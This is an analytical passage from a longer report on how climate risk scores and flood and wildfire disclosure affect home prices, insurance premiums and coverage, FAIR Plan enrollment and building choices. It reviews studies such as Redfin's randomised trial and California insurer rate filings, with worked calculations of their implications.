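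Bids changed much more than browsing did. The homes these users bid on had scores about 57% lower than the comparison group's, and the homes they bought had scores about 59% lower. Redfin's *Homebuyers With Access to Flood-Risk Data Bid on Lower-Risk Homes* reports a similar result in points. People who had been viewing homes with an average score of 8.5 then bid on homes averaging 3.9, while the comparison group's average stayed at 8.5. These figures cover only people who used Redfin's agents or its partners. The 57% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be nearer 40% or 75%. Browsing may have changed less because people can freely keep looking at homes they have already ruled out.

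People who saw the scores were about as likely to tour homes and make offers as people who did not. Among people who had been viewing high-risk homes, those who saw the scores made their first offer 7% sooner and were about 40% less likely to bid on a waterfront property. They searched for homes of the same price and size but accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for cycling. Fairweather and colleagues found no sign that they shifted towards homes at greater risk from fire, heat or wind. The response was similar across income levels, and in places that voted for Biden and places that voted for Trump.

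Redfin carried out the randomisation and supplied the data. Of the study's four researchers, Daryl Fairweather is Redfin's chief economist, and Sebastian Sandoval Olascoaga is a former employee who still does contract work for the company. Sandoval Olascoaga, Matthew Kahn and Robert Metcalfe received no payment for the research from Redfin or First Street. Random assignment keeps a company's preferences from biasing the basic comparison, but researchers still choose which groups of users and homes to report. The trial ended in January 2021 and its registry entry is dated 2024, so the entry can't show which comparisons the researchers planned beforehand.

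### From bids to prices

Redfin randomly chose which users saw the scores, so the share of a listing's viewers who had seen its score varied by chance. Fairweather and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect on prices. They measured the gap between a home's sale price and its asking price, because sellers who did not know about the trial could not have allowed for it when setting the asking price.

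For high-risk homes away from the waterfront, each extra percentage point of informed viewers lowered the sale price by $68 relative to the asking price. Raising the share of informed viewers from zero to 100% would therefore lower it by $6,800, or 1.7%, which the paper rounds to $7,000. For high-risk homes outside FEMA's flood zone, the corresponding drop was $5,300, or 1.3%. Less risky homes gained about $4,000 as more buyers competed for them. The researchers found no significant effect for homes on the waterfront or inside FEMA's zone, where they think prices already reflected the danger. They also found no significant effect across all listings combined.

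Most people shopping for these homes were outside the trial. About 40% of Redfin's users took part, and Redfin had about 20% of the market:

0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08

A home whose viewers in the trial had all seen the score had therefore reached only 8% of the market with it. If each additional informed buyer lowers the price by the same amount, informing everyone would lower it by

$6,800 / 0.08 = $85,000

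or about 21% of the price. That figure is a projection, while the 1.7% is an estimate from actual sales.

The calculation should include the 40% only if the share of informed viewers is measured among people in the trial. The paper's worked example defines the share that way, but its description of the regression divides by all Redfin viewers. Under the second definition, full exposure would reach 20% of the market, and the same arithmetic would give $34,000, or 8.5%.

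It is also doubtful that prices fall in proportion to the share of buyers who have seen the score, because house prices depend on the highest bids. Suppose ten people want a risky house. Each would pay $400,000 without seeing the score and $340,000 after seeing it, and the price is what the second-highest bidder would pay. The house then sells for $400,000 as long as at least two of the ten haven't seen the score. If each bidder has an 8% chance of having seen it, the expected fall in price is practically zero. At 50% the fall is about $600, at 90% it is about $44,000, and at 100% it is $60,000. A trial that showed the score to 8% of buyers in such a market would find almost no effect, and multiplying its result by 12.5 to estimate the effect of showing it to everyone would badly understate the fall.

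The projection could instead be too large, because real buyers differ from each other. Some don't mind the risk, and others know how to flood-proof a house. These buyers will buy once the price has dropped far enough. If everyone else turns to safer homes, those become more expensive and the risky ones look like better value. Sellers who know their scores can add flood barriers before listing. The scaling also multiplies any statistical error, so a $1,000 error in the original estimate becomes $12,500.

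Fairweather and colleagues consider $85,000 plausible because the average flood claim from 2016 to 2022 was $66,000. But a claim measures the loss after a flood has happened. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected losses from a 1% yearly chance of losing $66,000 have a present value of $13,200 (0.01 × 66,000 / 0.05). To justify a fall of $85,000, the chance would have to be about 6.4% a year, or 86% over 30 years. A home with a very high score could face that much risk, but a home at the edge of FEMA's zone does not.

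Redfin gave all its users the scores after the trial, so researchers can now study a market where they are widely available. Listings label scores of 7 and 8 "severe" and scores of 9 and 10 "extreme". Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure*, compared homes just above and just below the cut-off between these labels, before and after the sites began showing the scores. The "extreme" label lowered prices by 3.3% and kept homes on the market for a week longer. This measured effect is far smaller than 21%, but it covers only the difference between the two labels, and homes labelled "severe" may have lost value too.

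*The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports an 11% price drop for coastal homes and little response inland. That fits poorly with the Redfin trial, where prices fell only for homes away from the waterfront. The two studies agree better about FEMA's maps. According to the summary, coastal homes outside FEMA's flood zone lost the most, 16%. In both studies, the likely reason is that First Street's score gave buyers outside the zone new information.

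### Federal flood maps

FEMA's maps have affected buyers for much longer than First Street's scores, but putting a home in the flood zone imposes an insurance requirement as well as warning buyers. The 2.1% fall in prices that Hino and Burke measured therefore partly reflects the premiums buyers expected to pay. Its confidence interval just includes zero. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each new map had arrived two years early, and found no fall in prices at the false dates. They also found none among homes newly drawn into FEMA's moderate-risk zone, where federal law doesn't require insurance.

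Buyers who knew more paid less for homes newly drawn into the flood zone. Prices fell 6.9% when the buyer was a business, compared with 1.8% for other buyers. They fell 4.1% in states where sellers had to disclose the flood zone, past damage and flood insurance. That fall was significantly larger than in states with no disclosure rules only when the researchers left out Florida, which has an unusually high share of its houses in flood zones. Many ordinary buyers probably never look at the map. Hino and Burke cite a survey of homeowners in Colorado's floodplains in which only 8% had found out about the risk before making an offer.

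New York City provides a clearer test of how a flood map affects buyers beyond their experience of flooding. The city's flood maps had barely changed in 30 years when FEMA released new ones in January 2013, three months after Hurricane Sandy. The new maps came from updated simulations that did not use data from Sandy, so they put some homes that the storm had missed into the flood zone. *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains* (Gibson and Mullins, 2020) used sales from 2003 to 2017 to compare price changes for these homes with those elsewhere in the city.

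Homes that Sandy had not flooded lost 11% of their value when the new map put them in the flood zone. For homes that Sandy had flooded, average flooding in the storm had already lowered values by roughly 5% to 7%, and the map lowered them by only about another 3%, which was not statistically significant. People looking at a flooded house already had good evidence that it could flood, so they learned little from the map.

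The 11% still reflects both a change in buyers' beliefs and an expected rise in premiums. Gibson and Mullins separated the two with a model of how much buyers would pay to avoid risk. They estimate that the new map raised the yearly chance of flooding that buyers perceived for a spared home by 0.27 percentage points. That is substantial compared with the 1% yearly chance that defines the zone, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how cautious buyers are.

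### Fire-zone disclosure in California

No federal wildfire zone carries an insurance requirement, so a disclosure rule can come closer to changing only what buyers know. California rates land as having moderate, high or very high fire hazard, based on vegetation, past fires and simulated fire behaviour. Where the state is responsible for dealing with wildfires, sellers must tell buyers about any of these ratings. Where a local fire department is responsible, sellers had to disclose only "very high" ratings during the years that Ma, Walls and colleagues (2023) studied in *Risk Disclosure and Home Prices*.

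The researchers compared nearby homes with the same "high" rating on opposite sides of the line between state and local responsibility, where disclosure is required on only one side. They used sales from 2015 to 2022 and focused on homes built before 2008, because newer homes on the disclosure side must meet stricter fire rules. Homes with disclosure sold for 4.3% less. In Resources magazine, the researchers put the difference at $23,700 on a median price of $557,000. Among homes rated "moderate," disclosure lowered prices by 2.6%.

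The effect was larger in southern California, and it grew in 2020 and 2021 after several years of destructive fires. Margaret Walls, one of the researchers, attributes the growth to buyers noticing fire risk more (Gorey 2023, *What Will Make Home Buyers Consider Climate Risk?*). If she is right, the same rating can affect prices differently depending on recent fires.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The disclosure form also warns that the property may be hard to insure or develop, so the 4.3% measures the effect of the whole form. The line can also separate a city from land outside it, and buyers may care about differences in taxes or services. Walls herself is cautious about what such warnings mean to buyers, telling Insurance Journal in *Older Homes for Sale in California Now Come With Wildfire Warnings* (2025) that "you don't really know how people interpret the information they're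 given."

Studies of flood disclosure have produced similar figures. In *Adaptation to Natural Disasters by Better Information*, Lee (2021) found that home prices in high-risk areas fell by 4% as states adopted disclosure rules at different dates. In 2019, Texas began requiring sellers to disclose that a home was in a moderate-risk flood zone. In *The impact of 2019 changes to Texas' flood disclosure requirements*, McClain and Mota (2024), of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, found that prices in those zones fell by 4.2% compared with prices outside flood zones.

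Hino and Burke had found no fall in flood-zone prices when FEMA published a map, so the Texas result suggests that telling buyers about the zone during a sale matters more than making the same information available online. The effect in Texas was clearest 20 months after the rule began, so the Redfin trial may have been too short for the full effect of its scores to appear.

### Evidence of weaker or opposite effects

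Chen and Hilary, in *Housing Prices, Labor Markets, and Corporate Decisions*, found that flood disclosure laws raised house prices, which they attribute to greater transparency. This could be consistent with the other studies because most homes are outside flood zones. If buyers move towards safer homes, the average price in a state could rise while prices in flood zones fall. Buyers may also pay more for a house when the seller has to disclose its history.

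Realtor.com reported in July 2026 that buyers do not necessarily avoid high-risk homes. The scores could still have an effect, because a house that loses some of its bidders still sells if the price drops enough, to a buyer who accepts the risk in exchange for the discount.

Other influences on prices can be far larger than a score's effect. Home prices in Lee County, Florida, rose by 70% between 2019 and 2023, compared with 40% nationwide, even though Hurricane Ian destroyed nearly 10,000 homes in the county in 2022. A fall of a few per cent due to a score would be hard to detect in such a market without a comparison group.

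Owners may also be harder to persuade than buyers. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk didn't change their minds when they saw First Street's estimate. Sellers who are similarly unconvinced may hold out for the old price, which would help explain why homes labelled "extreme" take longer to sell.

### When a lower price corrects a mistake

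A fall in price corrects a mistake if the score brings the price closer to what the home's actual risk justifies. Hino and Burke estimated how large the discount would be if buyers took full account of FEMA's flood maps. A buyer could bear the expected damage, insure against all of it or do some of each, and the discount should equal the present value of the cheapest option. Using the cost of full insurance, they put the discount at 4.7% to 10.6% of the price, depending on the discount rate.

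The 2.1% fall they measured is well below that range. At a 5% discount rate, they estimate that homes in federal flood zones were overvalued by $43.8 billion in total ($26 billion at 7% and $85.4 billion at 3%). The falls of about 4% after disclosure are also below the range, which suggests that disclosure mostly corrects prices for flood risk. However, the benchmark assumes the maps are accurate, and some homes may lose too much value even if the average home does not.

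The imaginary creek house shows how that can happen. With its floor at three feet, its expected flood loss was $120 a year, worth $2,400 at a 5% discount rate. With its floor at one foot, the loss would be $720 a year, worth $14,400. First Street's score is 9 in both cases. If buyers take $14,400 off the price of the raised house, they overcorrect by $12,000. (They might reasonably ask for somewhat more than $2,400 off because floods also bring worry and disruption.) Even a score that is completely accurate about the water could cause this overcorrection if buyers read it as a forecast of damage.

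Fairweather and colleagues acknowledge that any flood model will overstate the risk in some places and understate it in others, and that the public sees First Street's scores without a margin of error. They warn that biased scores on a large platform could hinder adaptation to climate change. Sale prices can't reveal these errors, because buyers can't tell a mistaken score of 9 from a correct one, and both are likely to lower the price. A price drop caused by the score is therefore not separate evidence of flood risk.

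Whoever owns the home when the score is published bears the fall in price. If the score is right, later buyers pay less in return for taking on the risk. If it is too high, the next buyer gets a bargain at the seller's expense. The price may recover once someone corrects the score, but an owner who has to move for work and sells before then can't recover the money. If the score is too low, the buyer pays too much for the home and then has to pay for flood damage as well.

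Fairweather and colleagues estimate that their trial lowered the prices of 8,150 high-risk homes by a total of $57 million and raised the prices of 186,000 low-risk homes by about $100 million, and they call the result a net benefit. But buyers pay whatever sellers gain from higher prices, so these totals mostly describe transfers. A net benefit would come from people living in homes that suit them better, which the totals don't measure. The $57 million also works out to $7,000 a home, which is the estimated effect when every viewer sees the scores, but only about half the people in the trial saw them.

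Even an accurate score can move risk towards people with less money. After the sites began showing scores, buyers of homes labelled "extreme" had incomes 5.3% lower than buyers of homes labelled "severe", and more of them used mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Billings and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower prices, not to poorer households being less concerned about floods. These buyers paid less for their homes, but they may have little money left for repairs after a flood.

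Existing owners in poorer areas could lose too. Redfin reports that neighbourhoods where lenders once refused mortgages on racial grounds have a larger share of homes with high flood risk than others. For many families there, the house is most of what they own. Gorey adds that lower home values reduce the tax base of local governments that depend on property taxes. A town can usually raise its tax rate to make up the loss, which shifts more of the bill to owners whose homes kept their value. If it cuts spending on drains instead, flood risk may rise.

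## Measuring the effect of scores on insurance cover and premiums

Most mortgage lenders require homeowner's insurance, so a buyer can ignore a wildfire score much more easily than an insurer's reaction to it. The best evidence on that reaction comes from California, where insurers must submit their pricing formulas to the state and the filings are public. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) used the filings to calculate what six large insurers would have charged to insure each of 100,000 houses in areas exposed to wildfire. It compared these prices with each house's average annual loss from fire, which the data company CoreLogic estimated with a simulation-based catastrophe model. The expected loss averaged $303 per house in 2021, but was above $1,300 for almost 5% of the houses.

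### How an insurer turns a score into a decision

Before 2013, no large insurer in California's regulated market used another firm's wildfire score to set premiums or decide which homes to cover. By 2019, insurers that used some kind of wildfire score had about 68% of the market.

Some insurers use a score as an eligibility cut-off. In 2021, Allstate and Nationwide weren't offering new policies to most houses with a CoreLogic wildfire score above 30. The score runs from 5 to 100 and reflects slope, vegetation and closeness to land likely to produce embers. CoreLogic counts scores under 50 as low, so both insurers could refuse a new policy for a house with a score of 40 even though CoreLogic considers it low-risk.

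If a house is eligible, the insurer puts it in a risk class and adjusts the premium by that class's price factor. AAA Southern California had 19 classes, made by grouping zip codes. State Farm had about 12,000, based on a catastrophe model that rated every square kilometre. State Farm's classes accounted for 82% of the variation in CoreLogic's loss estimates, and AAA's for 16%. All five statewide insurers charged close to $2,400 a year on average, but the gap between the cheapest and most expensive insurer for the same house averaged almost $1,500.

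Most policies last a year, so an insurer can apply a new score at each renewal and decline to continue the policy. Before 2019, California's insurers ended about 2% to 3% of policies a year. Since then, they have ended policies more often in high-hazard areas.

Insurers also limit how much they cover in one area, because a single fire can burn a whole neighbourhood. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of burning down at a cost of $600,000. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year wherever the houses are. If they are scattered across the state and burn independently, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $850,000. If they stand so close together that one fire would destroy them all, the standard deviation is about $27 million, and the insurer must be able to pay $600 million at once.

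To prepare for such a year, the insurer has to hold more capital or buy more reinsurance. For an insurer with 30% of the market in high-hazard areas, Boomhower and colleagues estimate that this adds about 18 cents to the cost of each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss. An insurer that already covers much of a canyon may therefore turn down a house there, even though it would accept one with the same score elsewhere.

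### Why a coarser model attracts underpriced homes

Suppose an insurer puts two houses in the same class and charges each owner $600 a year for wildfire cover. One house has an expected annual loss of $200 and the other $1,000. A competitor with a better model can tell them apart and offers the owner of the safer house a policy for $300. The first insurer is left with the riskier house and loses $400 a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer that wins a customer by offering the lowest price has some reason to think it has underestimated the risk.

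An insurer can protect itself by charging more than the average loss for its riskier classes, and Boomhower and colleagues found this pattern. They estimated how much each insurer's premium rises when the expected wildfire loss rises by $1. An insurer covering only the loss and the cost of capital would raise its premium by at most about $1.18. State Farm's increase was close to that, while USAA's was $2.17 and Liberty Mutual's $2.46. In each of its riskier classes, Allstate charged enough for wildfire to cover the expected losses of roughly 90% of the houses.

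Insurers keep their customer lists confidential, so the researchers couldn't observe who had insured which house. They simulated competition by assigning each house to whichever of State Farm and one rival charged less. The houses that Allstate won had expected losses about 50% higher than houses in the same Allstate class that State Farm won. Real differences are probably smaller, because many people don't shop around. Customers ended only about 8% of policies a year, despite large price gaps.

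State Farm's prices might also fit CoreLogic's estimates well because both come from catastrophe models, even if those models estimate fire risk poorly. The researchers got similar results when they used public data from the US Forest Service, which makes this explanation less likely.

Boomhower and colleagues also modelled what happens to a whole risk class. Expected losses in the class are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, L. One large insurer can see each home's expected loss, and the others know only the range. Owners switch insurers only if they save more than an amount s, and the large insurer starts with a market share m. The other insurers then break even at a price of

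p = L − s√((1 + 3m)/(1 − m))

With invented values of L = $2,000, s = $200 and m = 20%, p is about $1,717. Before the large insurer got its better model, every insurer charged the average loss of $1,000. The large insurer now charges $1,517 for homes with expected losses below about $1,417 and wins all of them. For homes with expected losses between $1,417 and $1,917, it charges $1,917 and keeps only its existing customers. It declines the rest. The average price in the class rises to about $1,585, although no home's expected loss has risen.

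The increase is so large partly because only one insurer in the model is well informed. Boomhower and colleagues expect that competition among several well-informed insurers would bring prices closer to each home's expected loss. In most cases they tried, giving the other insurers better information also lowered the average price.

An insurer that can't raise its price enough for a class will stop insuring that class. In California, an insurer that asks for an overall increase of more than 6.9% is more likely to face a costly public hearing, and many of the 636 requests from 2008 to 2023 were for almost exactly 6.9%. This may help explain why Allstate and Nationwide declined new customers with scores above 30 instead of charging them more. But a detailed model doesn't guarantee that an insurer will stay, since State Farm had also begun to limit new policies by 2025.

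*The Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Risk Classification in Catastrophe Insurance* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) found that more detailed wildfire pricing in California substantially raises insurance costs for the homes most at risk. Households in riskier areas tend to have lower incomes, so it also shifts costs onto poorer people.

### Risk Rating 2.0

The National Flood Insurance Program, which wrote at least 90% of residential flood policies in 2018, has changed how it sets premiums nationwide. Under its old system, two identical houses in the same flood zone had the same premium even if one was 10 feet from the coast and the other 100 feet, as Fabian (2024) explains in *The Price of Risk*. The new system, Risk Rating 2.0, sets each building's premium using its rebuilding cost and the expected losses from three private catastrophe models. It has applied to new policies since October 2021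 and to all renewals since April 2022, according to FEMA's *Understanding Risk Rating 2.0* (2025).

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, used FEMA's figures to compare what existing customers in each zip code were paying in September 2022 with what they would eventually pay. The median increase across zip codes was $433 a year, or 63%. In the top tenth of zip codes, premiums will eventually rise by $2,072 or, in percentage terms, by 279%.

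New customers pay the full price immediately, but most existing customers' premiums can rise by no more than 18% a year. At that pace, a 63% increase takes about three years and a 279% increase about eight. GAO estimated that it would take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach their full price, and that the programme would collect $27 billion too little in the meantime.

#### How many households dropped cover

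The reform affected every zip code, so Gourevitch and colleagues used those where premiums would rise by 8% or less as the comparison group. They also allowed for changes that affected a whole county in a given month, such as a local flood that prompts people to buy insurance. The table gives the change in the number of policies by October 2024, relative to the comparison group.

| Eventual rise in the median premium | New policies | Existing policies |
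|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% |
| Over 94% | −39% | −13% |

Existing policies may have fallen less because the yearly cap had kept many premiums below their full price. Where premiums rose most, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of zip codes and by 32% in the richest quarter.

Some of these households bought private flood insurance instead. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the number of federal residential policies fell by 224,000, to about 4.33 million, while the number of comparable private policies rose by 75,000. The combined total fell by 149,000, so switching to private insurance doesn't explain the whole federal decline. These figures don't show how much of the change the reform caused. Some owners will have let their policies lapse because they sold the house. After earlier federal price rises, about a third of lapsed policies involved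 a sale.

Owners can also learn from a higher premium that their home is more likely to flood, which gives them more reason to insure it even though the higher price discourages them. Gourevitch and colleagues measured the combined effect of the price and this information, so the price increase alone may have deterred more people from buying insurance than the table suggests.

#### Separating the price from the news

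Fabian tried to separate these effects in Florida and North Carolina by studying where people built new homes. Risk Rating 2.0 changed premiums without changing flood-zone boundaries, building rules or access to insurance, so he could rule those out as causes. He calculated the old and new premium for every parcel of land, including those whose owners had no flood insurance. He then looked at whether the premium changes affected building more in places where people were less likely to already know about the danger.

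In North Carolina, higher premiums reduced building mainly outside the floodplain and in places with less experience of hurricane-force winds. Fabian concludes that people there learned something new from the premiums. In Florida, experience of hurricanes made no meaningful difference, and building responded mainly in floodplains and places with many second homes. He infers that buyers there already knew the risk and had been relying on cheap insurance. This evidence is indirect, because places with many hurricanes also differ from others in ways unrelated to what people know about floods.

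There is little evidence yet on how Risk Rating 2.0 has affected house prices. *The Capitalisation of Flood Insurance Premiums* studies single-family homes in Florida from 2016 to 2025. It reports that, for homes outside the Special Flood Hazard Area with only federal flood insurance, a $100 rise in the yearly premium lowers the home's value by 0.70%, or $2,800 on a $400,000 house. But the homes whose premiums rose sharply were usually ones that FEMA now considered riskier, so buyers may have been reacting to the risk as well as the higher premium.

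An earlier reform allows a better test: in 2013, the federal programme began phasing out subsidies for houses built in high-risk flood zones before the first local flood map. In *The Effect of Insurance Premiums on the Housing Market*, Ge, Lam and Lewis studied 4 million sales from 2009 to 2018. They measured how the price gap between older and newer houses changed inside the high-risk zones and subtracted the change in the same gap outside them. The reform lowered prices by 2%, with most of the effect on homes exposed to rising seas.

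FEMA hadn't announced any change in the physical risk to these houses, yet buyers seem to have inferred one. Federal insurance pays at most $250,000 for damage to a house, so the value of the lost subsidy can't keep growing with rebuilding costs above that limit. Ge and colleagues found that the fall in price did keep growing above it, and concluded that buyers had come to expect more uninsured damage. Their test indicates that some of the 2% fall came from this change in beliefs, but it doesn't measure how much.

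### From premiums to house values

A buyer who expects to pay an extra $1,000 a year forever, and who discounts future costs at 5%, faces an added cost with a present value of

$1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000

If the buyer takes the whole increase into account, the house is worth up to $20,000 less to them. The amount depends on how long they expect the increase to last and how much they value future money.

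| Expected increase in the premium | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year for 10 years | 5% | $7,700 |
| $1,000 a year forever | 7% | $14,300 |
| $1,000 a year forever | 5% | $20,000 |
| $1,000 at first, growing by 2% a year | 5% | $33,300 |
| $1,000 a year forever | 1% | $100,000 |

The price will fall by less if buyers don't ask about insurance before they bid. A buyer who pays cash can also go without insurance or choose a policy that covers less. If premiums rise across a whole region, buyers who need to live there can't avoid the increase by choosing a different house, so they have less room to bargain.

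Other factors make the fall larger. Buyers may treat the premium as a warning about damage that insurance won't cover, as they seem to have done in 2013. They may also worry that the next insurer will refuse to cover the house. Lenders also count premiums when they decide how much someone can borrow. An extra $1,000 a year is $83 a month, which would otherwise pay for about $13,900 of a 30-year mortgage at 6%. Buyers at their borrowing limit have to lower their bids by about that much, whatever they think of the risk.

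Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, measured a much larger effect than the 5% calculation predicts. Reinsurance prices for US disasters doubled between 2018 and 2024, which raised insurers' costs most in places where a hurricane or wildfire could destroy many homes at once. Keys and Mulder compared these places with others that had similar expected losses but less risk of a very large disaster. In the most exposed tenth of zip codes, the increase in reinsurance prices had added $425 to the yearly premium by 2024 and lowered home values by nearly $44,000 on average.

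At a 5% discount rate, a permanent increase of $425 a year would lower a home's value by only $8,500. A fall of $44,000 would require buyers to use a discount rate of about 1%, or to expect the extra cost to grow by about 4% a year forever. Keys and Mulder conclude that buyers expect the higher costs to last. They also find larger price falls where First Street's models project a growing risk of hurricanes and wildfires, so some of the $44,000 may reflect what buyers now believe about future disasters.

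### Separating scores from other causes of higher premiums

Premiums would have risen in recent years even if insurers had never used a risk score. Keys and Mulder inferred more than 74 million premiums from mortgage payment records and found that the average rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28% after inflation. Higher construction costs explain 35% of the growth. Another 20% came from an increase in what insurers charge for a given level of disaster risk. A zip code whose risk was one standard deviation higher had premiums about $220 higher in 2017 and $615 higher in 2024.

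Reinsurance accounts for some of that steeper charge for risk, including 45% of the increase in the most exposed tenth of zip codes. Scores may not account for all of the rest, because insurers may have adopted better models, raised their estimates of future losses, or both. California's insurers were adopting wildfire scores in the same years that the 2017 and 2018 fires wiped out several years of their profits.

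Price regulation can hide the effect of a score on premiums. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* explains that state price controls make it harder for insurers to set rates that reflect growing disaster losses. In a strictly regulated state, an insurer may respond to a high score by dropping the customer, and a study of premiums will miss that effect. Keys and Mulder checked their reinsurance results by letting the price of risk differ between states and by leaving out Florida. These checks address differences between states but can't show what insurers would have charged without price controls.

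The California filings come closest to isolating a score's effect on price. Boomhower and colleagues could compare two houses in the same zip code with the same rebuilding cost, age and roof type, at the same insurer on the same date. Reinsurance prices and state rules are the same for both houses, so any remaining difference in premium comes mostly from the wildfire class. They had no records of which customers each insurer dropped, so they couldn't do the same for non-renewals or tell how many Californians lost their insurance because of a score.

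### Insurers of last resort

Californians who can't find a private insurer can turn to the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort. It wrote nearly 10% of the state's residential policies in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California’s Climate Insurance Crisis* (2026). The plan covers only fire, so owners have to buy a separate policy for other damage.

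The California FAIR Plan had 668,609 policies in December 2025, up 146% since September 2022, and insured $724 billion of property, according to the California Assembly Insurance Committee. Intelligent Insurer's *California FAIR Plan exposure growth slows Q1, now up 25% YoY* (2026) reports that the plan added 15,779 policies and $27 billion of exposure in the first quarter of 2026. It grew by another 12,305 policies in the second quarter, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026). This brings the total to about 697,000 policies in mid-2026, including commercial ones.

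The number of California FAIR Plan residential policies fell by 4,951 in October 2026, the first monthly decline on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). CBS News' *California's FAIR Plan enrollment declines for first time in its history* reports that more than 17,000 residential customers left that month, so about 12,000 others must have joined.

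The state's insurance department had attributed the plan's slower growth earlier in the year to the return of private insurers. By August, 11 groups of home insurers had committed to staying and expanding in California. But the plan also raised its rates by an average of 29.1% in mid-October, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%*, which gave customers another reason to leave. The October total doesn't show how many of the customers who left found a private policy and how many went without insurance.

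High wildfire scores can't explain all of the FAIR Plan's growth. A Bloomberg analysis found that 14% of the plan's policies and 28% of its exposure were in mostly urban areas with lower fire risk, according to United Policyholders' *California’s FAIR Plan carries growing load as insurers retreat beyond wildfire zones*. Insurers may have dropped some of these homes to reduce their total exposure in a city, or because they were cutting back across the state.

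An insurer that drops a risky house can still bear part of the losses on it. California's private insurers share the FAIR Plan's profits and costs according to their share of the state market. If an insurer with 20% of the market drops a house and the plan takes it on, the insurer still bears about 20% of any loss that falls on the plan's members. It can reduce that share only by shrinking its business elsewhere in the state, including in places with little fire risk.

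### How a changed pool alters the next model

When customers switch insurers, they change the claims that each insurer will use to fit its next pricing model. In the risk class from the earlier example, expected losses are spread evenly from zero to $2,000. Suppose an insurer with a coarse model covers every home in the class and sets each year's price at the previous year's average claim, starting at $1,000. A competitor then offers each owner a premium equal to that home's expected loss, and owners switch if they would save more than $200. The table leaves out random variation in real claims.

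| Year | Price | Expected losses of the homes that stay | Share of homes that stay | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $800–2,000 | 60% | $1,400 |
| 2 | $1,400 | $1,200–2,000 | 40% | $1,600 |
| 3 | $1,600 | $1,400–2,000 | 30% | $1,700 |
| 4 | $1,700 | $1,500–2,000 | 25% | $1,750 |
| Long run | $1,800 | $1,600–2,000 | 20% | $1,800 |

Each time the insurer raises its price, the safest remaining customers leave and the average claim rises by half as much as the price did. This is the same self-fulfilling pattern as in the disinvestment example, with ε = +0.5, but here the houses haven't changed. The price settles at $1,800, which matches the insurer's claims. The average house in the class still has an expected loss of $1,000, so the insurer will overcharge most new applicants.

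The competitor's records have the opposite bias because it has attracted the safer homes. Another company that fitted a coarse model to those claims would underestimate the risk to the whole class. An insurer with an eligibility cut-off gets no claims from the homes it declines, but the FAIR Plan's records will include many of their losses. A modeller who combined the plan's claims with those of private insurers could recover much of the missing information.

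When a household drops flood insurance and doesn't replace it, no insurer records its later flood damage. After Risk Rating 2.0, the number of policies fell most where premiums rose most, and fell more in poorer places. Future claims will include less of the damage in those places, so a modeller who looked only at total claims could mistake a loss of customers for a fall in flood damage. Dividing claims by the number of insured homes removes that error, but the result will still be too low if the homes that dropped out flood more easily. This problem affects federal premiums less than prices fitted directly to claims, because federal premiums rely on catastrophe models, whose damage curves depend only partly on past claims.

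## Tracing the effect on building, protection and migration

A score can lower a house's price or raise its insurance premium without changing what the next flood or fire destroys. The damage changes only if people respond by building elsewhere, building differently, strengthening a house or neglecting it. Economists have found large responses like these where a government map comes with building rules, but they don't yet have comparable evidence for a score that buyers simply read on a website.

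### Florida's flood zones

The most complete evidence comes from Florida, where *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) examines 40 years of building in and around federal flood zones. FEMA draws these zones by simulation, and inside them the lowest floor of a new house must be above the level that a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year would reach. The paper uses separate research designs to test whether the rules changed where builders put houses and whether they changed how high the houses stood.

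To measure the effect on location, Ostriker and Russo compared land just inside the flood zone's edge with land just outside it. They digitised 120 sheets of the original maps, almost all from 1977 to 1984, because current maps would have made the comparison misleading. Owners can get land taken out of the zone by raising it with earth or by showing that FEMA made a mistake, and those with a house on the land have more reason to try. Engineers had drawn the original boundaries from crude elevation data, so the land on either side should have been similar. Aerial photographs from around that time support this, showing no jump in development at the line. By 2016, land just inside the line was 4.2 percentage points less likely to be developed than land just outside it, which amounts to 18% less new building since about 1980.

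In flood zones, 60% of houses built shortly before their community joined the National Flood Insurance Program and adopted its building standards stood above the 1% flood level. Among those built shortly after, the share was 90%, and yearly insurance payouts were $1.60 lower for every $1,000 of cover.

Those changes are measured, but the effect on total damage is simulated because there is no Florida without flood zones to compare against. Ostriker and Russo modeled where people choose to live and where landowners choose to build, fitted the model to the differences at the boundary, and combined it with First Street's simulated flood losses. They estimate that the rules reduce expected flood damage to new houses by 60%. About 15 percentage points of that reduction come from builders putting new houses elsewhere, and about 45 come from raising the houses still built in the zone.

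The percentages are more consistent than the dollar amounts. The 2022 paper puts the total saving at about $7,800 per new house, which implies expected damage of $13,000 without the rules. Ostriker and Russo's 2023 summary puts the saving from relocation at 15%, or about $1,000 per new house, which implies expected damage of only about $6,700.

The 60% figure also depends on First Street's flood model, which classifies more than a fifth of the parcels in the sample differently from FEMA, and on the assumption that builders would raise houses only if the rules required it. Ostriker and Russo found some support for this assumption, since raised houses sold for about the same price as others even though their owners paid lower premiums. If buyers have since become more willing to pay for a raised floor, less of the effect is now due to the rules.

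The 60% is the effect of a map backed by building rules and an insurance requirement, so it is little guide to what a score could do alone. Three-quarters of it comes from work that buyers didn't pay extra for. A builder who saw only a high flood score would have had little financial reason to raise the floor.

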